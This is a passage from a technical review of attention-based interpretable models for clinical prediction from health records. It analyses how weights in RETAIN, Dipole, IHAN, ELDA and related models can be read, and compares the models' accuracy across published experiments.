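The product $\alpha_j \gamma_{jk}$ would be a real coefficient if the network had no recurrent steps, because the context vector would be $\sum_j \sum_k \alpha_j \gamma_{jk} e_{jk}$, where $e_{jk}$ is the code's embedding. With a recurrent network between the two levels, $\alpha_j$ multiplies a state that mixes information from several visits, as in Dipole, and the product doesn't multiply anything in the model. Suppose the second network is a forward GRU whose update gate is 0.99 at visit 2, so that its state after visit 2 is almost the same as after visit 1. If visit 2 has a weight of 0.7 and one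 of its codes has a weight of 0.9, the code scores 0.63, although almost nothing from visit 2 has reached the context vector.

Bai and colleagues point out a second problem with the recurrent network over codes. Such a network treats its inputs as ordered, but the codes in a visit have no order. Sorting the same codes differently could therefore change both the weights and the prediction.

Multiplying visit weights by code weights is invalid if there is even one recurrent step between the two levels. For instance, the model in *Asthma Exacerbation Prediction and Risk Factor Analysis* applies its visit weights to the outputs of an LSTM, so multiplying them by any code weights would also be invalid.

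Fang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Attention Network for Medical Condition Identification*, avoid this problem with a model called IHAN. As in RETAIN, the recurrent network only computes weights. The visit vector is a weighted sum of plain code embeddings, and $\alpha_j$ multiplies that vector instead of a hidden state. The logit therefore splits exactly into contributions:

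$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_j \sum_k \omega_{jk}, \qquad \omega_{jk} = \alpha_j\, \gamma_{jk}\, W e_{jk}$$

Even here, a code's score depends on $W e_{jk}$ as well as on the product of the two weights. A code with $\alpha_j \gamma_{jk} = 0.63$ contributes nothing if $W e_{jk}$ is zero, and lowers the risk if $W e_{jk}$ is negative.

Fang and colleagues trained IHAN on 292,968 members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance for older people. It predicts stage 3 chronic kidney disease in 2020 from the records of the previous three years. The model uses raw codes, including about 46,000 for diagnoses, instead of groups of codes, so its explanations can be more specific than RETAIN's. Each laboratory code also includes whether the result was abnormal, so an explanation can name a low kidney filtration rate rather than just a kidney test. IHAN processes diagnoses,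 procedures, laboratory tests and drugs separately, then combines them with a third set of weights, which is another factor in each feature's contribution to the prediction.

IHAN's contributions are simpler than RETAIN's because $W e_{jk}$ is a fixed number for each code after training. A code that raises one patient's score has a positive contribution for every patient, and only the size varies. In RETAIN, the $\beta$ vector can reverse the sign.

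This simplicity has a drawback. IHAN's weights are all positive and sum to one at each level, so the logit is a constant plus a weighted average of fixed code scores. Suppose a patient has a single visit, diabetes has a score of 2, hypertension has a score of 1, and the constant is −2.

| Codes in the visit | Code weights | Contributions | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| diabetes | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
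| diabetes, hypertension | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.2, 0.4 | −0.4 | 40% |

Hypertension contributes +0.4, yet adding it lowers the predicted risk because it takes weight away from diabetes. A doctor who reads +0.4 as "hypertension raised this patient's risk" would misunderstand the model. The numbers are invented, but the same follows from the formula for any two codes of the same type with different scores in a single visit. RETAIN sums the embeddings in a visit instead of averaging them, so a second code doesn't automatically dilute the first.

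### Weights on raw measurements

Doctors can't read the dimensions of an embedding, so some developers apply attention directly to the measurements. Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this for intensive care in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*. They took 56,841 stays from MIMIC-III, cut each to at most 14 days, and described each day with up to 225 variables, such as the highest diastolic blood pressure or whether the patient received a drug. For each day, separate models predict sepsis, a heart attack, and treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin.

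If $x_k$ is the list of 14 daily values of variable $k$, the model computes

$$a_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k x_k), \qquad y_k = a_k \odot x_k$$

and gives the weighted values $y_k$ of all variables to an LSTM. Each weight belongs to one measurement on one day, without any of the calculation that RETAIN needs to get from embedding dimensions back to codes.

However, the softmax runs over the days of one variable at a time, so every variable gets a total weight of 1, whether or not it helps the prediction. The weights can show which day has the largest weight for a variable, but not which variable matters most. The following invented scores for two variables show the difference.

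| Variable | Scores on days 1 to 3 | Weights, softmax over days | Day 3 weight, softmax over variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure | 3, 3, 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Stomach drug | 0, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.12 |

With a softmax over days, the stomach drug has the larger weight on day 3 only because its scores vary more from day to day.

Kaji and colleagues rank variables by their weights on a given day. For one patient, the highest-ranked variable on the day of a heart attack was nitroglycerin, a drug that widens blood vessels. For a patient with sepsis, the top variables in the days before included the antibiotic ceftriaxone and ranitidine, which protects against stomach ulcers. These rankings are plausible, since doctors give nitroglycerin for heart attacks and often protect severely ill patients against ulcers. But drugs may rank higher because a drug given on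 one day stands out from the other days, while the weight of a vital sign that matters throughout the stay is spread over all of them.

The same limitation affects a finding about the whole group. Kaji and colleagues note that age and a history of heart disease received less attention than other variables in the heart-attack model. They attribute this to the model's training data, which contained only patients who had a heart attack. But every variable receives the same total weight, so the finding can only mean that the weights for age and history of heart disease had no high peaks on single days.

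The weights also depend on the entire list of values, so a weight on day 3 can reflect a measurement from day 10 if the chart covers the complete stay. The researchers filled the missing days of shorter stays with zeros, which the model removes only after the attention step. For a patient who stayed four days, part of each variable's weight therefore falls on the ten filled-in days.

After the attention step, the LSTM can amplify, reverse or discard any weighted value. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't show whether a variable raised or lowered the risk. They also caution that the highlighted drugs are often the doctor's response to the illness. A model that predicts a heart attack from nitroglycerin mostly reflects what the doctor already suspected. The explanation may be useful here because it exposes this problem. At a threshold of 0.5, only 2% of the heart-attack model's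 next-day alarms were correct, so nearly all the accompanying charts would explain false alarms.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, apply the softmax in the other direction, across features. Each patient's feature weights therefore sum to 1 and can be compared with one another. The model is not recurrent. It takes a single list of 105 features for each of 736 patients with heart failure and predicts whether the patient will return to hospital within a year.

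In two example patients, NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, had the largest weight, 0.114 in the first and 0.192 in the second. If all features were weighted equally, each would get about 0.01. NT-proBNP was among the top ten features for all 736 patients, which is plausible for heart failure. The next-largest weight was on sodium for the first patient and on systolic blood pressure for the second.

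A further network processes the weighted features, so these weights also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. For the first patient, Chen and colleagues link a weight of 0.024 on calcium channel blockers, a group of blood-pressure drugs, to a guideline that warns against them in some patients with heart failure. The weight would look the same if the model had learned that the drugs protect such patients. As in RETAIN, a feature with the value zero adds nothing, even if its weight is large.

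### A linear output with nonlinear weights: INPREM

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *INPREM*, avoid a nonlinear network after the weights. Their model is linear in the input features, and all nonlinear relations within and between visits go into the weights. In general form,

$$\text{logit} = b + \sum_j \sum_k m_{jk}(X)\, x_{jk}$$

where $X$ is the whole record and $m_{jk}(X)$ is the coefficient that the model computes for feature $k$ in visit $j$. The products $m_{jk}(X)\, x_{jk}$ form a contribution matrix, with one signed number for each feature in each visit.

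INPREM's feature contributions have the same general form as RETAIN's, and both leave out a feature's effect on the coefficients of other features. INPREM's main addition is an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. Zhang and colleagues run the model many times on the same record, randomly switching each learned weight on or off. The spread of the results shows how much the prediction depends on particular learned weights. A separate branch of the network estimates the noise in the data.

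Consider two patients with three runs each.

| | Logits in three runs | Average logit | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | −1.2, −1.0, −0.8 | −1.0 | 23%, 27%, 31% |
| Patient B | −3.0, −1.0, 1.0 | −1.0 | 5%, 27%, 73% |

Standard RETAIN runs once and might give both patients 27%. With repeated runs, the doctor can see that the prediction for the second patient is much less certain.

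An explanation can change between runs even when the prediction does not. In one run, a dysrhythmia might contribute +0.9 and an anticoagulant −0.3, while in the next both contribute +0.3. The total is +0.6 each time, so the prediction's uncertainty would not reflect the change in the anticoagulant's sign. Developers could detect such changes by also reporting the spread of each contribution across runs. Agreement across runs would only show that the model is consistent, since every run uses the same formula and leaves out the same indirect effects.

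### When two features matter together

Like RETAIN's contributions, any list of single-feature scores hides interactions. Suppose a model gives a logit of −3.0 for a patient with neither of two conditions, −2.8 with the first alone, −2.7 with the second alone, and −1.5 with both. Separately, the conditions add 0.2 and 0.3, so one would expect −2.5 for both. The extra 1.0 is their interaction:

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither}) = -1.5 + 2.8 + 2.7 - 3.0 = 1.0$$

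A list might divide the total rise of 1.5 into 0.7 and 0.8, but the same list would fit a model in which the conditions add 0.7 and 0.8 independently.

#### ELDA: weights on pairs of measurements

Cai, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *ELDA*, give each pair of features its own vector. If $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of two measurements from the same hour, the model computes

$$r_{ij} = e_i \odot e_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \neq i}\big(w_i^\top r_{ij} + b_i\big), \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

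The vector $c_i$ summarizes how feature $i$ combines with all the others. The model joins $c_i$ to $e_i$, applies a ReLU and a linear layer, and passes the results for all features to a GRU. A second attention step combines the GRU's last state with each earlier state.

In ELDA, Cai and colleagues compute each embedding by blending two learned vectors according to the reading's value. An average reading can therefore still affect the prediction, whereas it counts as zero in the glucose forecasts of De Bois and colleagues.

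ELDA was trained on 12,000 intensive-care admissions from a public competition and 21,139 from MIMIC-III, using 37 features over 48 hours. It predicts death in hospital or a stay of more than seven days. The main example is a diabetic patient with lactic acidosis, a dangerous buildup of lactate that makes the blood acidic. The table shows the weights on pairs of features that include glucose at hour 13, when the patient's glucose was about six standard deviations above average.

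| Feature paired with glucose | Standard deviations from average | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen share in inhaled air | 0.85 | 3.7% |
| Heart rate | 3.32 | 3.5% |
| Lactate | 10.41 | 3.4% |
| Temperature | −2.16 | 3.3% |
| Bicarbonate | −2.37 | 3.2% |
| Mean arterial pressure | −0.50 | 3.2% |
| Blood pH | −1.79 | 2.7% |
| Hematocrit (share of red cells in blood) | −0.96 | 2.3% |

Glucose has 36 possible partners, so an equal share would be 2.8%, and all the weights in the table are close to that. Cai and colleagues conclude that the large weights match the medical knowledge used to diagnose lactic acidosis, but low pH, one of its defining signs, has a weight slightly below the equal share. Lactate also has a smaller weight than the oxygen setting, although it is far more abnormal.

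Each pair also has two weights. When the model processes pH, lactate has a weight of 4.1%, but when it processes lactate, pH has only 1.8%. The vector $r_{ij}$ is the same in both cases, so neither number alone measures the strength of the interaction. The weights for each feature sum to one, so even a feature that doesn't interact with anything would get a full set of them.

The design of the embedding strongly affects the attention weights. When Cai and colleagues trained a variant that multiplies each value by a vector, as is usual, lactate received more than 50% of glucose's attention for the same patient while glucose was abnormal. They explain that extreme values produce long embeddings, which receive large weights. A doctor would conclude from this variant's chart that lactate dominates, and from the other model's chart that lactate is one of many features with similar weights.

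As a test, Cai and colleagues set all of the patient's lactate values to the average. Lactate's largest weight, on mean arterial pressure, fell from 5.0% to 3.1%, and its weight on temperature fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. This shows that the weights respond to abnormal lactate. But Cai and colleagues report only the changes in the weights, not in the predicted risk, so the test doesn't show that the model's output depended on these pairs. To measure the interaction of lactate and glucose, they could have set each to its average separately and then both together, and applied the formula above to the four logits.

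#### Chain-of-Influence: links between visits

ELDA's pairs combine features from the same hour. Li and Padman (2025), in *Chain-of-Influence*, want to show how an early finding affects later ones, such as a fall in kidney function that leads to new drugs and then to hospital stays. Their model uses two bidirectional LSTMs to compute weights for visits and for embedding dimensions, and transformer layers to exchange information between visits. For feature $i$ at visit $t$, it computes a local score, and then a link to feature $j$ at a later visit $t'$:

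$$C_{t,i} = \alpha_t \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\, W_{emb}[k,i]\, x_{t,i}, \qquad I(t,i;\, t',j) = C_{t,i}\; A_{t,t'}\; C_{t',j}$$

$A_{t,t'}$ is the attention between the two visits, averaged over all the transformer layers and their parallel attention components.

The local score looks like a RETAIN contribution, but it leaves out the output weights, the transformer layers and the small network that makes the prediction. Its sign therefore doesn't show whether a feature raised the risk. A feature with the embedding (0.8, −0.8) and equal $\beta$ values would have a score of zero, even if it strongly affected the prediction through the later layers.

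A more basic limitation is that the link $A_{t,t'}$ is one number for two visits, whichever features it connects. Suppose anemia has a local score of 0.5 and diabetes 0.4 at the earlier visit, heart failure has 0.6 and infection 0.3 at the later visit, and $A_{t,t'}$ is 0.2. The link from anemia to heart failure is then 0.2, and so is the link from diabetes to infection.

| | Heart failure, later visit | Infection, later visit |
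| --- | --- | --- |
| Anemia, earlier visit | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Diabetes, earlier visit | 0.048 | 0.024 |

The link to heart failure is twice as strong as the link to infection in both rows, and the same ratio would hold for any other earlier feature. If the model had learned that diabetes matters only together with a later infection, this table could not show it. With 38 features, the formula produces 1,444 links between two visits from 76 local scores and one attention weight.

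Li and Padman tested the model on 65,366 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV and on 1,422 patients with chronic kidney disease, whom doctors saw every three months for two years. For the kidney patients, the model predicts progression to end-stage disease. In one case, they trace a chain from stage 5 kidney disease at one visit through the next two visits to the prediction, and describe it as self-reinforcing. Stage 5 disease is effectively irreversible, so the chain is plausible, but the diagnosis also tends to recur at every visit. If it has a large local score each time, multiplying those scores produces a strong chain whether or not the earlier record changed how the model used the later one.

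Li and Padman checked the single-feature scores by removing inputs. In the kidney data, masking the highest-scored feature changed the logit by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.11 for a low-scored one. This supports the ranking of single features. They did not test the links this way, so the chains lack comparable evidence. They also caution that the chains are statistical associations rather than causal pathways.

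### The designs compared

In the table, a design is time-aware if it uses dates or the length of gaps between visits, not just their order. Where scores sum to the output, the sum includes a constant and gives the output on the logit scale, with the weights held fixed.

| Design | Unit scored | Signed? | Sums to the output? | Time-aware? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dipole | hidden state, read as a visit | no | no | no |
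| RETAIN | code in a visit | yes | yes | optional, with dates as an extra input |
| Timeline | code in a visit | no | no | yes, with a curve for each code |
| GRNN-HA | code within a visit, and visit | no | no | no |
| IHAN | code in a visit | yes, with one fixed sign per code | yes | no |
| Kaji and colleagues | variable on a day | no | no | no, fixed daily steps |
| Chen and colleagues | feature, without visits | no | no | no |
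| INPREM | feature in a visit | yes | yes | no separate time term |
| ELDA | pair of features in an hour, and pair of hours | no | no | no, fixed hourly steps |
| Chain-of-Influence | feature in a visit, and link between two visits | yes, but the sign doesn't show the direction of risk | no | only through gap lengths among the MIMIC-IV inputs |

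## Does finer explanation cost accuracy?

Published comparisons show no consistent loss of accuracy from explaining predictions by single codes instead of whole visits. RETAIN, which explains predictions by code, is more accurate than visit-level models in some experiments and less accurate in others, usually by less than three percentage points. Some loss would be plausible, because RETAIN can only split its logit by code if the path from the codes to the logit stays linear, while Dipole has no such restriction. Whether models with built-in explanations predict less well than models without them is a separate question. RETAIN's larger losses are to boosted trees and pretrained transformers, but these differ from it in much more than how they explain a prediction.

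### The closest test of granularity

Choi and colleagues evaluated heart failure prediction on 3,884 patients who developed the condition and 28,903 who did not. They used the full Sutter data to predict diagnoses at the next visit. For both tasks, they trained on 75% of the patients, tuned on 10% and tested on 15%.

| Model | Unit its weights score | Heart failure, AUC | Next visit, recall@5 | Next visit, recall@10 |
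| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on code counts | code, over the whole record | 0.7900 | 43.15% | 55.84% |
| Feedforward network on code counts | none | 0.8256 | 50.72% | 65.02% |
| Plain recurrent network, two layers | none | 0.8706 | 55.18% | 69.09% |
| Visit weights from a feedforward network | visit | 0.8624 | 52.15% | 65.81% |
| Visit weights from a reverse-order recurrent network | visit | 0.8717 | 53.89% | 67.45% |
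| RETAIN | code in a visit | 0.8705 | 54.25% | 67.74% |

RETAIN and the plain recurrent network predicted heart failure almost equally well. On next-visit diagnoses, RETAIN scored about one point lower in recall@5 than the plain network, and both models with visit weights scored lower still. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that RETAIN is "slightly inferior" on this task.

The last two rows come closest to a controlled test of whether finer explanation reduces accuracy. The same researchers trained both models on the same patients, and both models compute one weight per visit with a recurrent network that reads the visits in reverse order. Choi and colleagues call the visit-weights model a "degenerated version" of RETAIN. Moving from visit weights to code contributions lowered the AUC by 0.0012 and raised recall@5 by 0.36 points.

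The visit-weights model is an imperfect control because it uses a second recurrent network to embed the visits, so its weights apply to hidden states, as in Dipole. RETAIN instead uses its second network to compute $\beta$ and embeds each visit as a plain sum. Removing $\beta$ from RETAIN would not give a cleaner test. With linear embeddings, the logit would still split by code into terms of the form $\alpha_j W W_{emb}[:,k]$, so the model meant to be coarser would also provide code-level explanations. Code contributions depend on the linear path from codes to logit, and the experiment does measure any loss of accuracy from that path when $\beta$ is there to compensate.

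The comparison can't rule out a modest loss of accuracy, however. The AUCs of the four recurrent models have standard deviations of about 0.008. If the errors of the two models were independent, the 95% interval for the difference of −0.0012 would run from about −0.024 to +0.021. Choi and colleagues tested both models on the same patients, so the real interval is probably narrower, but they don't report it. They estimated the standard deviations by resampling the test patients, which leaves out the variation from retraining a model. They give no standard deviations for recall.

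How a model computed its visit weights affected accuracy more than whether it explained predictions by visit or by code. The two visit-weights models both explain predictions by visit, yet they differ by 0.0093 in AUC and 1.74 points in recall@5. The AUC gap is about eight times as large as the one between the better of these models and RETAIN, and the recall@5 gap is about five times as large. When different teams build a visit-level and a code-level model, design choices such as how to compute visit weights can easily hide any effect of granularity.

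### Dipole against RETAIN

Ma and colleagues compared Dipole with RETAIN on their two claims datasets. Their main measure is the share of correct predictions when a model makes as many predictions as the next visit has categories.

| Model | Direction | Unit its weights score | Diabetes claims | Medicaid claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain recurrent network | forward | none | 0.4336 | 0.4282 |
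| With location-based attention | forward | visit | 0.4529 | 0.4627 |
| With general attention | forward | visit | 0.4566 | 0.4600 |
| With concatenation-based attention | forward | visit | 0.4572 | 0.4609 |
| RETAIN | reverse | code in a visit | 0.4373 | 0.4668 |
| Dipole without attention | both | none | 0.4490 | 0.4593 |
| Dipole, location-based | both | visit | 0.4645 | 0.4811 |
| Dipole, general | both | visit | 0.4466 | 0.4746 |
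| Dipole, concatenation-based | both | visit | 0.4653 | 0.4700 |

The best version of Dipole beat RETAIN by 2.8 points on the diabetes claims and by 1.4 points on Medicaid. This gap may not be due only to RETAIN's explaining codes, because Dipole also processes the visits in both directions. Without any attention, processing them in both directions improved on the plain network by 1.5 and 3.1 points on the same two datasets.

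The forward networks with visit weights are a fairer comparison for RETAIN because they also run in one direction. They scored 1.6 to 2.0 points higher than RETAIN on the diabetes claims and 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on Medicaid. Ma and colleagues attribute both results to RETAIN's reverse order, which they think hurts when most visits concern one disease and helps when the diseases vary. They did not test this by running RETAIN forward. If they are right, the differences come from the order of processing, not from RETAIN's finer explanations.

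The figures for Dipole are also higher because they come from the version that did best on each dataset, chosen after the results were known. The concatenation-based version was best on the diabetes claims and the location-based version on Medicaid, while the general version did worse on the diabetes claims than Dipole without attention. On Medicaid, RETAIN trailed the concatenation-based version by 0.3 points on the main measure but beat it on accuracy@k at every cutoff from 5 to 30.

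These experiments don't show that explanation generally reduces accuracy either. RETAIN beat the plain recurrent network by 0.4 points on the diabetes claims and by 3.9 on Medicaid, whereas Choi and colleagues found that the plain network did slightly better at predicting next-visit diagnoses. The difference may be partly due to the strength of the baselines. Choi and colleagues gave their plain network two layers to match RETAIN's complexity, while Ma and colleagues describe theirs as visit embeddings fed to a GRU and don't mention a second layer.

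### Timeline against Dipole

Bai and colleagues compared models on predicting the disease group behind a patient's next hospital stay, but did not include RETAIN.

| Model | Unit its weights score | Hospital stays only, accuracy | All visits, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the most common group | none | 0.212 | 0.245 |
| Plain LSTM, forward | none | 0.299 | 0.511 |
| Plain LSTM, both directions | none | 0.298 | 0.516 |
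| Dipole, location-based | visit | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| GRNN-HA | code within a visit, and visit | 0.301 | 0.519 |
| Timeline, forward | code in a visit | 0.314 | 0.526 |
| Timeline, both directions | code in a visit | 0.315 | 0.530 |

Timeline, which gives the finer explanation, was more accurate than Dipole by 1.2 and 0.7 points on the two datasets. But Timeline also uses the number of days between each visit and the hospital stay it has to predict, while Dipole uses only the order of the visits. GRNN-HA, which weights codes but uses no dates, did slightly worse than Dipole on both datasets. This suggests that Timeline's advantage comes from the dates rather than the code weights. The evidence is weak because GRNN-HA also treats the codes in a visit as ordered, which puts it at a disadvantage. Bai and colleagues could have settled the question by training Timeline without dates or Dipole with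 them.

The gains are also small given the size of the test sets, which contain about 4,500 and 20,000 predictions. On the hospital data, Timeline made about 54 more correct predictions than Dipole. Two standard errors of a single accuracy are about 0.014 on that dataset and 0.007 on the larger one, which is as large as the gaps. Since both models were tested on the same patients, a paired test could still have found a real difference, but Bai and colleagues don't report such a test.

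### Tuning and the best of 100 iterations

Ma et al. and Bai et al. both ran 100 iterations for each method and reported the best performance. Neither group specifies whether it chose the best result using the validation data or the test data. If they used the test data, chance inflates every score somewhat, and more so for models with less stable training.

Suppose two models both average 46% test accuracy over their iterations, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for one and 0.1 points for the other. The highest of 100 independent scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best score would be 46.75% for the less stable model and 46.25% for the other, although they are equally good. The real effect would be smaller because successive iterations produce similar scores, but the gap between Timeline and Dipole on the larger dataset was only 0.7 points.

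Developers also know their own model best. Choi and colleagues list the ranges they searched to choose RETAIN's settings, but only the final settings for its competitors. They settled on 128 positions for RETAIN's embeddings and states, and a dropout rate of 0.6 (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting). Ma and colleagues gave every model 256 positions and a dropout rate of 0.5, but identical settings can suit one model better than another.

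Ma and colleagues also changed RETAIN's output layer because, they said, the original was for yes-or-no predictions. They don't specify the replacement. Choi and colleagues had already used RETAIN to predict 283 diagnoses at once, as they report in an appendix to their paper, so there was an original version for this type of task.

These problems can plausibly shift a score by about a point, and most of the differences between visit-level and code-level models are no larger than that. However, none of the problems shows that a ranking is wrong.

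### The reviewers' objections to the heart failure study

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Choi and colleagues called the design of the heart failure task a "fundamental mistake". The input covers the 18 months before diagnosis or, for patients without heart failure, the 18 months before their matched patient's diagnosis. A doctor seeing a new patient has no such date to count back from. The reviewer recommended making a prediction at every visit instead, so that the time until diagnosis varies.

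A second reviewer suspected that the input included heart failure codes. The window ends at the diagnosis date, which should exclude most of them, but the selection rules could let some in. If a patient's first two heart failure codes were more than 12 months apart, Choi and colleagues took the date of the later one as the start of the diagnosis. The earlier code would then fall inside the window if it was recorded 12 to 18 months before that date. They don't report how many patients this affected.

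Both objections cast doubt on whether an AUC of 0.87 would hold up in a clinic. They matter less for comparing RETAIN with the other recurrent networks, because every model received the same windows.

The experiment may exaggerate how much accuracy a doctor gives up by using a simple model, because Choi and colleagues gave logistic regression only total code counts. The first reviewer pointed out that there are standard ways to include time. The review doesn't name one, but an example is to use separate counts for the last month and the last year. The plain recurrent network beat logistic regression by 0.081 in AUC. The feedforward network, which received the same counts as logistic regression, closed 0.036 of that gap without any information about order. Time-based features might have closed part of the remaining 0.045.

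Later researchers relied on this result. In *Context-aware Health Event Prediction via Transition Functions on Dynamic Disease Graphs*, Lu, Han and Ning (2021) left out logistic regression because the RETAIN paper and one other had "proven" it "not good". But *Language Models Are An Effective Patient Representation Learning Technique* (2020) had already cited a study in which logistic regression on simple counts predicted death, readmission and long hospital stays almost as well as a combination of three complex neural networks. It also cited a study in which boosted trees and random forests, which both combine many decision trees, consistently beat neural networks on a range of clinical outcomes.

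### All three models on the same patients

Lu and colleagues ran Dipole, RETAIN and Timeline on the same data as baselines for their own model, Chet, so they had no obvious reason to favor any of the three. They used 7,493 patients from MIMIC-III and a sample of 10,000 from MIMIC-IV, tested on 1,000 from each, and trained every model five times. The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations across the five runs.

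| Task and data | Dipole (visits) | RETAIN (codes) | Timeline (codes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-visit recall@10, MIMIC-III | 24.98% (0.27) | 26.13% (0.18) | 25.75% (0.13) |
| Next-visit recall@10, MIMIC-IV | 27.38% (0.35) | 28.02% (0.47) | 29.00% (0.21) |
| Next-visit recall@20, MIMIC-III | 34.02% (0.21) | 35.08% (0.22) | 34.83% (0.14) |
| Next-visit recall@20, MIMIC-IV | 35.48% (0.29) | 34.46% (0.13) | 37.13% (0.39) |
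| Heart failure AUC, MIMIC-III | 0.821 (0.003) | 0.832 (0.003) | 0.823 (0.003) |
| Heart failure AUC, MIMIC-IV | 0.887 (0.002) | 0.890 (0.003) | 0.875 (0.001) |

The two code-level models, RETAIN and Timeline, each beat the visit-level model, Dipole, in five of the six rows. If finer explanations reduced accuracy, Dipole should have come first. RETAIN and Timeline also differ from each other by as much as they differ from Dipole.

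The differences may not mean that code-level models are better. The standard deviations reflect variation across repeated training runs and don't account for the choice of test patients. Only about 157 of the 1,000 MIMIC-IV test patients had heart failure. By a standard approximation, a different sample of that size would typically change an AUC of 0.89 by about 0.017, which is more than any of the gaps in the last row.

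The MIMIC records are also too short for visit weights to matter much. Excluding the stay to be predicted, MIMIC-III patients average 1.66 hospital stays, so at least a third of them must have only one. Dipole gives the latest visit no weight, so it has no visits to weight for these patients. The result is weak evidence about patients with 20 or 50 visits.

*Memorize and Rank* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning language models to predict diagnoses, reports the same three sets of scores. They match those of Lu and colleagues to the last digit, so they were almost certainly copied rather than replicated. The paper's new result is its language model's recall@20 of 49% on MIMIC-III, compared with 35% for RETAIN. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, since the same seven-billion-parameter model reached only 25% with ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement came from teaching the model the codes' definitions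 and groupings and training it to rank all the codes together.

### Recent comparisons of visit weights and RETAIN

In Yu and colleagues' 2025 experiments on MIMIC-IV, Dipole had a higher AUC than RETAIN on seven of eleven tasks, and RETAIN was ahead on the other four. The gaps ranged from 0.032 in favor of Dipole, on heart failure, to 0.016 in favor of RETAIN, on acid reflux. But in Lu and colleagues' test on the same database, RETAIN was slightly ahead on heart failure. The ranking thus depends on how researchers select patients and train the models, even for one disease in one database.

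The clearest evidence that finer explanation lowers accuracy comes from *PathCare* (Sui, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared RETAIN with a GRU that has a basic attention mechanism. The models predicted death and readmission in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and death among Spanish COVID-19 patients. The GRU had the higher AUC on four of the five tasks, by 0.009 to 0.016, and the higher area under the precision-recall curve on all five, by 0.013 to 0.066. The largest precision-recall gap was for death in MIMIC-III, where the GRU scored 0.522 (± 0.026) and RETAIN scored 0.456 (± 0.045).

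However, the two models differ in more than granularity, since RETAIN also has a linear embedding and processes visits in reverse order. The paper also describes its data inconsistently. In the text, 12% of MIMIC patients died in hospital and about 16% were readmitted, but a table lists about 30% for both outcomes, with identical patient counts.

### RETAIN beside plain networks, transformers and boosted trees

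Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use RETAIN as a baseline for newer models. In *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of preparing the data, using MIMIC-IV and EHRSHOT, a public dataset from Stanford. *PyHealth 2.0* (2026) describes an open-source toolkit with standard versions of many health-record models. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) predicted whether patients' asthma would get worse.

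The table shows RETAIN's AUC minus each competitor's, so a negative number means RETAIN did worse. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

| Comparison | Tasks | Against a plain recurrent network | Against a transformer | Against boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | 11 on MIMIC-IV | −0.026 to +0.052 | −0.090 to −0.011 | – |
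| Sui and colleagues | 5 | −0.019 to +0.032 | – | – |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | 4 | −0.005 to +0.014 | −0.049 to +0.026 | −0.162 to −0.040 |
| *PyHealth 2.0* | 5 (plain network: 1) | −0.029 | −0.009 to +0.020 | – |
| Du and colleagues | 3 | – | −0.123 to −0.074 | −0.112 to −0.038 |

There is little sign that RETAIN's built-in explanation makes it less accurate than a plain recurrent network. RETAIN did better on nine of the eleven tasks tested by Yu and colleagues and on three of the five tested by Sui and colleagues. It did worse in the one comparison in *PyHealth 2.0*, but no model in that test did well. The AUC for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III was 0.549 for RETAIN and 0.578 for the plain network, and at the standard threshold neither correctly identified any patient who died.

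Transformers are often more accurate, but the size of their lead depends on pretraining, which is earlier training on a large collection of other records. In *PyHealth 2.0*, RETAIN beat the transformer on four of five tasks. Du and colleagues pretrained their transformer on roughly half of a collection of 75 million patients, and it beat RETAIN by 0.07 to 0.12. On EHRSHOT, which has only 6,739 patients, RETAIN had an AUC of 0.65 for predicting admission to intensive care, against 0.84 for CLMBR, a model pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients. RETAIN was not pretrained in these tests, so much of the gap may come from the additional data.

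The boosted trees of Chen, Zhu and colleagues also had an advantage in their input, which was counts of recorded events. RETAIN received hourly values from one day of intensive care or the week before discharge, excluding variables that were missing more than 90% of the time. A week of data is not much for predicting pancreatic cancer within a year, and on that task RETAIN scored only 0.636, against 0.781 for the trees. The plain LSTM, which had the same hourly input but gives no explanation, scored slightly lower than RETAIN, at 0.622.

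The asthma experiments are more convincing because Du and colleagues gave RETAIN, boosted trees and logistic regression the same information about laboratory values. The numbers in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Asthma task | RETAIN | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 0.593 (0.577–0.612) | 0.594 (0.578–0.611) | 0.647 (0.630–0.665) |
| Controlled, symptomatic or severe attack | 0.544 (0.532–0.556) | 0.603 (0.586–0.619) | 0.656 (0.640–0.671) |
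| Severe attack | 0.650 (0.632–0.667) | 0.666 (0.649–0.684) | 0.688 (0.672–0.704) |

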